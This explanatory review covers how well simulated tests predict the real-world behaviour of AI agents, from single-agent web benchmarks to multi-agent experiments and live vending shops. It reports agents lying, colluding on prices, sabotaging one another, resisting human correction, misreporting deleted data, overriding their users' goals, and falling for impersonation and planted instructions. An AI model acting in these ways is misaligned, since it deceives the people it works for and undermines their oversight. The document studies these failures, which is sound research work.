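*WebChoreArena* (2025) tests agents on tedious chores in self-contained imitation websites and on 70 chores written for real ones. GPT-5 completed 48.3% of the chores on the imitations and 31.4% on the live sites. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate fell from 36.8% to 24.3%. GPT-4o's rose from 3.4% to 5.7%, but it completed only four live chores.

With 70 live tasks, the margin of error is about 10 or 11 points for the two stronger models, so the drop is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because the live tasks were similar to the imitation ones but not the same, and many real websites block automated visitors. An agent that can't get past a security check fails however well it understands the page. The three models kept the same order on the live sites, so the imitation sites were a better guide to the models' ranking than to their scores.

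Results for 2026 models are also low on live sites. In *ClawBench* (April 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of eight models, completing 33.3% of 153 everyday tasks such as shopping, booking travel and applying for jobs. Every model failed the same 68 tasks. The paper contrasts these results with much higher scores in controlled browser tests, but those tests contain different tasks. Live tests aren't always hard. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) attributes the high scores on some earlier web tests partly to a narrow range of tasks and sites, and to agents that used a Google search instead of navigating the site.

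Live tests also tend to leave out the tasks with the most serious consequences. *MobileGym* (2026), which describes a simulated phone, selected 67 tasks to repeat on a real phone but had to drop eight. Three would have changed an account irreversibly, one would have used something up, and four needed a history that the real phone didn't have, such as past meetings. Most refunds would fall into the first group.

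A live site may not change during the test either. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that meaningful redesigns happen over long periods. To measure their effect on the real web, a tester would have to repeat the same tasks for months, and the correct answers might also change in that time.

### Whether artificial faults stand in for natural ones

Planted faults avoid these problems. Kraishan could identify wrong values as the agents' weak point because nothing else about the tasks, models or tools changed. But like scripted changes, planted faults cover only what the test's designer thought of.

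Bug reports can show test designers problems they might not have thought of. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) links each of its 22 perturbations to a documented software bug or a published study. In one report, a user's typo ended up in the name of the tool the agent called. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent's software froze.

In a test of 21 models, mostly small open ones, on 199 short tasks, typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Near-duplicate tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors in tools by about 30, and misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40. Larger models weren't reliably better. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell 28 points with runtime errors and 33 with misleading descriptions.

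Rabanser and colleagues found almost no loss from tool faults, partly because they tested stronger models and partly because their agents rarely saw a fault. In *AgentRobustBench*, the first call always fails and the agent has to respond by itself. It earns full credit for retrying with the correct call. At the returns desk, retrying after a payment timeout could cost the retailer another $140, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent handles timeouts safely.

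Fault rates are usually arbitrary too. *Bench2Robust* (2026) makes 40% of tool calls go wrong and states plainly that this is not an estimate of real failure rates. The retailer can correct for the rate if it knows its own. Suppose the desk settles 80% of cases when every call works and 50% when at least one call times out. If 2% of live calls time out and each case needs ten calls, the share of cases with a timeout is

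1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

and the expected success rate is

0.82 × 80% + 0.18 × 50% ≈ 75%

A clean test would have predicted 80%, and a test with a timeout in every case 50%.

This calculation assumes that timeouts occur independently. Real timeouts often come from an outage that affects every case for an hour, and retrying doesn't help until it ends. In Kraishan's experiment, each fault occurred once, and then the tools worked normally. An agent could do well in that experiment and still keep calling an unavailable payment service throughout an outage.

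A tester can measure whether planted faults predict real performance. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robotics method called SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few that researchers also run on a real robot. The simulated trials make the estimate more precise only if their results closely match the real ones in the trials run both ways. When the match was poor, they added nothing. Such checks are still uncommon for language-model agents. Li and colleagues found established ways to check that an environment is correct, but much less work on whether it resembles the real world.

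### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means training or testing a system across many deliberately varied environments instead of one. Ordinary training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J in a single environment. With domain randomisation, each run takes place in an environment e drawn at random from a chosen range, and training looks for the policy with the highest average:

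average over e of J(π, e)

The designer doesn't need to know exactly what the real world is like, as long as it falls within the range. Roboticists vary friction, weight, lighting and sensor noise. In 2017, Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine trained a drone to fly indoors using only randomised simulated images, and it then flew in real buildings. For the returns desk, the range might include field names, delays, error messages and the order in which the tools appear.

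Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tried this with a small language model. They took an existing training recipe with about 4,000 examples and replaced every clean example with an altered one, such as a request with typos or a tool list with duplicates. They left out errors from running tools so they could test whether the training carried over to those errors.

Compared with the original training, the varied training reduced the accuracy lost to running errors by about 27%, from 31.5 points to 23.1. Accuracy on clean tasks stayed about the same. The model seems to have learned to keep trying. Among its failures on tasks with running errors, the share in which it stopped without making another call fell from 47% to 34%. The varied training also included near-duplicate tools, but it did not reduce the losses they caused.

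In a further experiment, training helped more when it included the kind of variation being tested. On tasks with misleading tool descriptions, the original model was correct 18.8% of the time. Training on other kinds of alteration raised this to 23.0%, and a training set of the same size that included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3%. Training without any misleading descriptions therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement that training with them did.

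For the same reason, a retailer that tests its desk in varied environments should keep some kinds of variation out of development. If its engineers have already adjusted the agents to handle renamed fields, a good score on renamed fields is weak evidence that the agents will handle other unexpected changes. The faults that Zhou, Yuan and colleagues held back were artificial, and the tasks were short. Their experiment is evidence that training on some planted faults helps with others, but it did not include a real-world test like the drone's flight through a real building.

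## Other agents as a source of unpredictable input

A tester can simulate a timeout at the payment service and repeat it exactly, because the timeout doesn't depend on how the refund agent handled the last one. Input from a partner that reacts, such as a supplier, is much harder to repeat, because the supplier's next message may depend on how the refund agent handled the previous one. The refund agent's behaviour then helps to produce the input it receives.

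### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Suppose the intake agent writes in its summary that the coffee machine arrived damaged, although the customer said it began to leak after a month. The policy agent approves the refund as transport damage, and the refund agent claims the money from the courier instead of the supplier. Both handle their input correctly, but the retailer still loses its credit from the supplier. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* warns that when one agent invents a fact, others can pick it up, record it and base decisions on it.

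How much harm this does depends on how often agents catch the errors they receive. Suppose each of the three agents introduces an error in 2% of the cases that reach it in good order. If no agent ever corrects another, the share of cases that end up wrong is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

If each agent catches half of the errors it receives, the share that is wrong after agent k is

eₖ = 0.5 × eₖ₋₁ + 0.02 × (1 − eₖ₋₁)

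which gives 2.0%, 3.0% and 3.4% for the three agents. A tester who gives each agent correct input can measure the 2% but not the catch rate. To measure that, the tester has to feed each agent the errors its partners really make.

Agents also act at the same time. While the refund agent prepares the payment, the supplier's agent may offer the customer a new machine. Each decision is reasonable given that agent's records, but the customer gets both the refund and the machine. A different order of events would have prevented this, and even three agents can interleave their actions in hundreds of thousands of ways.

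### The usual test team

Most tests of multi-agent systems leave out these difficulties by design:

| | Usual test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Copies of one model | Several models, which their owners replace without notice |
| Roles | Assigned at the start | A partner's role and authority may be unclear |
| Timing | Turns in a set order | Any agent may act at any moment |
| Owners | One owner with one goal | Several owners whose goals partly conflict |

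In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes deployed systems in which a main agent divides a request among specialised agents, often from different companies.

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., May 2025) argues that most "multi-agent" systems built on language models lack what researchers have meant by the term since the 1980s. Developers train the models one at a time to answer users, so any cooperation comes from an orchestrator, the program or agent that hands out the work. They also design the environments on the assumption that every agent is a language model that communicates in text. The agents usually take turns, or work in parallel without affecting one another. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that model or discuss agents acting at independent times, in a field where one list has more than 1,400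 articles. Of the more than 60 papers they examined that mention emergent behaviour, only a few define a way to measure it.

La Malfa and colleagues list the main replies to their argument. One is that an orchestrator is enough to coordinate complex work, and that most practical uses don't need an open environment. Another is that natural language works well enough as a medium, since researchers have cut the number of tokens (pieces of text) that agents exchange, in one case by 28% to 73%. La Malfa and colleagues respond that these savings require tuning that doesn't transfer to new tasks. Defenders point out that biologists and economists study emergence mainly by observation too.

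The reply about orchestrators is convincing for the retailer's own three agents, because the retailer can put them under one program and make them wait for one another. It doesn't help with the supplier's agent, which that program can't control.

La Malfa and colleagues wanted developers to train models to cooperate and compete, and developers have since begun to, with mixed results. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), reports that OpenAI trains agents to work under an orchestrator and believes that this made them more likely to defer to other agents. Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, Claude then lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

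The usual test team also shaped early research on failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 200 runs of popular multi-agent systems from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. Specification issues, such as disobeying the task or repeating steps, made up 41.8% of failures, misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification, made up 36.9%, and poor checking of the result made up 21.3%. In a first trial, the annotators hardly agreed on how to classify the failures, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They revised the definitions until agreement reached 0.88.

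The shares have probably changed with newer models. A more lasting limit is that the list of types came from teams working on a shared task, and none of the 14 types covers a partner that lies or works for somebody else.

### Many copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes experiments in which agents had more freedom. In one, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Each could open a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, under any name, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". According to Anthropic, agents with the same model and harness and similar context tend to do the same thing, even when they have a huge range of options.

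Agents that all make the same choice can overload a shared resource. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, a tactic that helps an agent only if the others don't use it too. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Similar behaviour can also remove competition. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. In a single round, every seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, so prices should fall almost to cost.

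Repeated rounds change the calculation. Let Π be the total profit per round at an agreed high price, n the number of sellers, and γ the weight a seller gives to the next round compared with this one. A seller that keeps to the agreement earns Π/n in every round. One that undercuts takes nearly all of Π once, then earns nothing if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. Keeping to the agreement pays if

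(Π/n) / (1 − γ) ≥ Π, or γ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With three sellers, γ must be at least 0.67, and with eight, at least 0.875. Agents that care enough about later rounds can therefore profit from keeping prices high. In Anthropic's experiment, agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A test with only one round, or with rivals whose prices never change, would have shown no collusion.

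### What more variety would change

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. This variety should make shared failures smaller. Suppose the 30 agents had been split evenly across six models, and 60% of the agents on each model had chosen the same branch name, with a different name for each model. The largest group with the same name would then be about three agents instead of 18. If one of the six models misread a supplier's new message format, the agents on the other five could keep working. Anderson similarly recommends that the model monitoring a group of agents come from a different model family.

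But variety also creates pairings that nobody has tested. With m models there are m pairings of a model with itself and m(m − 1)/2 pairings of two different models:

| Models in use | Same-model pairings | Mixed pairings | Share of pairings that are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 71% |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 90% |

If each developer tests its model only with copies of that model, 190 of the 210 possible pairings among 20 models go untested. If all 20 are equally common and agents meet at random, 95% of encounters are between different models. This variety makes a single fault less likely to affect every agent at once, but it also makes an agent more likely to meet a partner it has never been tested with.

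In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents shared a limited computing budget. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. A developer who tested Opus 5 only with copies of itself would therefore never see how it responds when a partner cancels its work.

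Agents may also be less varied than they look. Twenty suppliers might use agents with different names that all run on the same three models. Anthropic still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Sharing information and choosing partners

When agents hold different facts, the group's decision depends on what they tell one another and whom they believe. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these private facts settled the choice in favour of the better option. Anthropic ran 400 trials per model. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17%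 to 36%. Guessing would have scored 50%, but the shared facts were misleading by design, so the result doesn't mean that groups usually do worse than chance.

Another of Anthropic's experiments tested the opposite mistake, believing too much. An agent chose routes and made similar decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still got about 85% of its routing decisions right, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Telling agents to be generally more sceptical might help them catch the liar, but it could also make a group ignore the one member with the decisive fact.

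Agents that choose among strangers face both problems. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. A customer agent searches for restaurants or contractors, asks questions, receives proposals and pays. The score for each purchase is

U = V × F − P

where V is the value to the customer of having the need met, F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If those items cost $20 on average, a suitable meal for $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22, while a meal for $18 without the required outdoor seating scores −18.

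When the customer agents received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score. With ordinary search, going from three results to 100 reduced the total score by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. A test with three businesses would therefore have overestimated how well these agents do with 100.

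All the models strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors it was 4.5 times. The customer lost nothing by taking the first proposal if the competing ones were equally good, as the businesses were in a related test of search order, but loses out when a better offer arrives a few seconds later. A test in which agents take turns in a fixed order would leave out differences in response speed.

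Some business agents also put false claims or hidden instructions for the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent their payments to the manipulative business. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The agents also did not learn from earlier purchases, so a business could not find out over time which claims worked.

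### Agents whose owners want different things

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model contradictory tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on the same machine, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents came to assume over four hours that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out.

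How these conflicts ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each one. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. Conflicts between copies of Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 mostly ended within two hours. Even the more capable models were not always peaceful. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce.

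In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents ended the conflict by holding a speed contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up their own tasks. Two of the three users did not get the program they wanted, and nobody had consulted them. A test of such situations should record both whether the agents reached a settlement and whether their users would accept it.

Paliskara and colleagues studied milder conflicts, in which users had different goals but a reasonable compromise existed. They compared a single coordinator serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could send messages. Five models took part, though not in every setting. These are the results for two of them:

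| What the users shared | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline (same measure) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar (urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

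In a fourth setting, where users shared a group order or booking, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The teams failed for different reasons in different tasks. In the computing budget task, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, and the share for GPT-5.6-sol fell from 82% to 25%. In the group order task, the main problem was that agents often ordered before reading their messages. The user's request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%.

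Letting agents message one another did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could only read shared notes succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for those that could also send messages.

Some simple remedies worked well. The researchers reran failed group orders with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun unchanged. That nearly half succeeded without any change also shows that a single run gives a tester little information. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the teams' success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both figures are higher than the coordinators' scores in the table, though the coordinators did not have those instructions.

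Separate agents therefore don't have to do worse than a coordinator. But these remedies all need someone who can set rules for every agent, and Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always possible when systems arise on their own. The retailer can tell its own agents to read every message before paying, but it can't make a supplier's agent do the same.

### Teams with one owner and one goal

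Large teams of identical agents can be very effective under a single owner. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A task like this suits a team because the proof checker rejects invalid steps, which keeps other agents from building on them, but most work has no such checker.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why. One of its tasks was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is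 fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less.

It can't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27. The average cost is then at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore have to choose between safety and cost. The researchers gave the task to a single agent, and to a team with a project manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. A second task was to build a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The table gives the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points:

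| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted either gap from the single agent's score or from the other gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it, often because the problem lay outside their own part. Across all the models, the single agent's safety score was 24.1 points higher than the team's. This difference fell by 84%, to 3.9 points, once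 the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

That figure depends on another model's reading of the agents' records, and the researchers had already told that model the outcome of each run. The model had to support its judgements with quotations, but knowing the outcomes may still have influenced them. For the recommender, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

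The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the team and measured the result. Giving agents a group chat didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review one another's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, helped more often. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. It brought teams close to the single agent's score on both tasks, although the Opus 4.6 team still scored 8 points lower on the recommender.

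All the agents in each team were copies of one Claude model, so the study doesn't show whether a safety lead would work with mixed models. At the returns desk, the retailer could make one of its agents responsible for the outcome of each case and let that agent stop a payment, but the retailer could not give it authority over the supplier's agent.

### Whether safety carries over from one agent to a group

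Anderson argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups because a group can lack properties that all its members have. He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can resist human correction as a group even when each of them accepts it. A group may also be able to do things that no member can do alone.

Some kinds of safety carry over from individual agents to the group. If no agent ever writes a customer's card number in a message, the group never does either. Rules about totals or combinations may not carry over. Suppose the retailer lets its refund agent pay up to $100 per complaint without approval, and later adds a goodwill agent with the same limit. Both can obey the rule while one customer receives $200. A harmful task can also be split into pieces that look harmless, so each agent may agree to do its share. Anderson reports that attackers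 have already used this method against Claude.

The studies show that one agent's good behaviour is not enough to predict how a team of the same agents will behave, but they don't show that groups are always less safe. Sonnet 4.6 teams were almost as safe as the single agent on the sepsis task, and most of the newer models showed only small gaps in the consulting tasks that Srinivasan and colleagues also ran. The single agent is also an imperfect standard, since it may itself make a poor choice between safety and cost. The studies provide less evidence about groups of different models, which hardly any of these experiments included.

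Developers' own published tests add little on this point. Anderson found in late August 2026 that system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested new models, contained only two kinds of multi-agent test: Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. His count seems slightly too low. According to the newsletter Natural 20's *mythos 5 just got released*, the Mythos 5 card also reports that a main agent with helpers scored 93.3% on BrowseComp, a web-research test, more than any single-agent version. That result measures how well a team finds information, not how safely it behaves. A retailer could not use it to predict how Mythos 5 would respond to a supplier's agent that keeps changing its terms.

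## What happened when agents were let into more open settings

Letting agents meet unfamiliar partners is one way to learn how they respond to them. Since 2025, several groups have given agents access to live information, real people or real money and watched them for days or months. The settings differ in what can reach the agents and what the agents can affect. Agents in the least open setting read real news but can harm only one another, while those in the most open one sell goods and direct paid staff.

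### A simulated town with live news

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The town has more than 40 places and 120 tools, and some tools work only in certain places. An agent has to go to the town hall to vote on a new law, for example. The agents follow New York's weather, read real news and can search the internet. They need energy to survive. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the software allows all three.

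The researchers ran five towns with the same roles, rules and news schedule. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate, with real dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose fast until the town collapsed | A few proposals |
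| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | None |
| All four | 3 | 237, levelling off after a fast rise | The most votes, with little agreement |

Some models behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Grok agents broke a rule in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents had no violations on their own and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. Tests that use only copies of one model would miss this effect.

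The evidence for the size of these changes is weak. The all-Grok town lasted only four days, so the two Grok rates may come from different stages of a town's development. Three violations by Claude agents could be chance. The researchers repeated each set-up and saw the same broad pattern, but the figures come from one run per town. They also used cheaper models instead of each developer's best.

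The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had run out of credits when the town's ledger showed that it hadn't. A scoring rule that counted only forbidden actions would have given this town a perfect score. Likewise, the returns desk's database could be entirely correct while an agent misleads a supplier about its contents. Lies are also difficult to count. In the mixed town, a language model flagged 28 possible deceptions, but the records confirmed only 12.

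The study doesn't show what effect the live news had, because every town had it. The researchers can switch the feeds off, so they could compare matched towns with and without live news.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

The agents in *Emergence World* dealt only with one another. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), with email, group chat and permanent storage, and could edit its own instructions. Each had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

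A customer-service test usually has one customer per conversation, whose identity the agent can check against a database, and the agent starts each conversation with no memory of the others. Several of the failures could not have occurred under those conditions:

- A researcher posed as an agent's owner by changing a display name. The agent noticed this in the channel where they had already been talking. In a new private channel it had no record of the earlier conversation, accepted the false identity and deleted its own files when asked.
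- An agent refused to reveal a Social Security number that the researchers had planted in its owner's email. When someone asked for the text of the emails instead, it sent the number along with everything else.
- An agent agreed to follow a set of rules in an online document that an outsider could edit. The outsider later changed the rules, and the agent removed people from the chat server. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.
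- Two agents, told to reply to each other's messages, kept going for at least nine days.

The returns desk could have the same trouble with a supplier's terms. If the policy agent approves a link to a web page instead of a saved copy, the supplier can change the terms afterwards.

The agents' own reports were sometimes wrong. One agent, asked to delete a secret email, wiped its local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. A test that scores the final state would catch this error, but there may be no such check after deployment.

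The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge an email's sender, and another refused to pass harmful instructions to other agents. In another case, a researcher asked both Claude agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. The one that refused later warned the other that the request resembled an attempt at manipulation, and they agreed to be more careful. Testing either agent alone would not have revealed this benefit.

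Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that serious failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't document every failed attempt. The software was also immature. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people prompted most of what the agents did.

Although the experiment used separate machines, it was not fully closed. One agent wrote about the deleted email on Moltbook, a public social network for agents, and an agent from outside the laboratory put it on a list of "arrests". Anderson discusses more serious incidents from July 2026, in which agents being tested by OpenAI and by the UK AI Security Institute affected outside systems. A test environment may not be closed, so testers have to check what an agent can reach before they run it.

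### Months of shared history in the AI Village

In the AI Village, agents deal with outside organisations and build up a longer history. The research group AI Digest started it with four agents working two hours a day. According to Asterisk, it has grown to 27 agents, from several developers, working eight hours a day. They share a group chat and can use email and online documents. Each goal, such as reducing global poverty or running a merchandise store, lasts one to three weeks.

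The agents have to rely on summaries to keep track of their work. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. This process tends to preserve conclusions better than the doubts attached to them.

During the poverty project, the agents built a website for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that their website was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that the charity used the website to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. A test that ends after one conversation could show an agent misreading the rejection, but not the claim growing as the agents passed it on.

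People couldn't always correct such errors. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. When humans told them it didn't exist, they treated their records of the search as evidence that it did and interpreted the correction as gaslighting. In a later game, they voted out an agent that had stopped working properly. An administrator explained that the fault was technical, but the agents let the vote stand. A retailer that relies on staff to correct its agents would need to test whether the agents still accept a correction after several rounds of summarising.

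Asterisk's account comes from an outside observer who followed the project and chose revealing incidents. It doesn't report how many of the agents' emails contained no exaggeration. Asterisk compares the Village to a field site and says it isn't a controlled experiment.

### A simulated shop and a real one

The closest available comparison between a test and real use involves vending machines. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, built a simulated vending business and then helped Anthropic run a real one.

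*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500, charged it $2 a day and let it order stock, set prices and collect the takings. The simulated customers never speak. A formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products. If an item's price elasticity is −2, for example, a price 10% above normal reduces sales by about 20%.

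In the spring of 2025, the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* put an agent in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment.

| | *Vending-Bench* | *Project Vend*, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | A sales formula | Anthropic employees, who could message the agent |
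| Suppliers | GPT-4o, using facts about real wholesalers | Andon Labs staff, playing the wholesaler |
| Restocking | A second agent | Andon Labs staff |
| Length | Five runs per model, up to 2,000 messages each | One run of about a month |
| Result | Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average | The shop lost money |

The main new input was conversation with customers. Employees talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were nearly all of its customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. The shop's value fell most steeply after the agent bought a lot of metal cubes, a novelty employees had asked for, and priced them below cost. The agent also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft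 drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

*Vending-Bench* couldn't have revealed this weakness, because its simulated customers couldn't ask for discounts, but it had already shown that an agent could lose touch with reality over a long run, as later happened in the real shop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average doesn't show that its net worth grew in only three of the five runs, or that the worst run ended with $476. In the shortest run, the agent acted as if its orders had arrived early, failed to restock the machine and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI. In the real shop, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

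The pair can't be used to measure the sim-to-real gap, because the model, tools and length all differed and there was only one real run. The real shop was also partly artificial, since the agent's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. Anthropic reports that the employees who were its customers immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, which most shoppers would not do.

### How the real shops changed

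By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), more than 500 people had used them, and agents on six models had sold over $14,000 of goods. None had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000.

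The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) went better than the first. Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it records of customers and purchase costs, a web browser and a way to take payment before ordering. Weekly losses largely stopped, and the business opened vending machines in New York and London.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the full price of a sale. It turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price for onions months in advance, both agents were ready to agree, and another employee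 had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

A third agent, which designed clothing and other branded goods, was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate. Anthropic also got good results from a simple procedure that made the shopkeeper research the price and delivery time before answering a request.

It's hard to say which change made the shop profitable because Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and team during the same months, and the employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Similarly, a returns desk could look much improved if its most persistent customers gave up.

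Andon Labs has since moved on to whole shops and cafés. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna chooses the products and prices for a shop. It also hired two people, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Bloomberg headlined its 2026 report on the shop's early results *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*. Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* cites news reports that the shop had taken only $2,000 by then.

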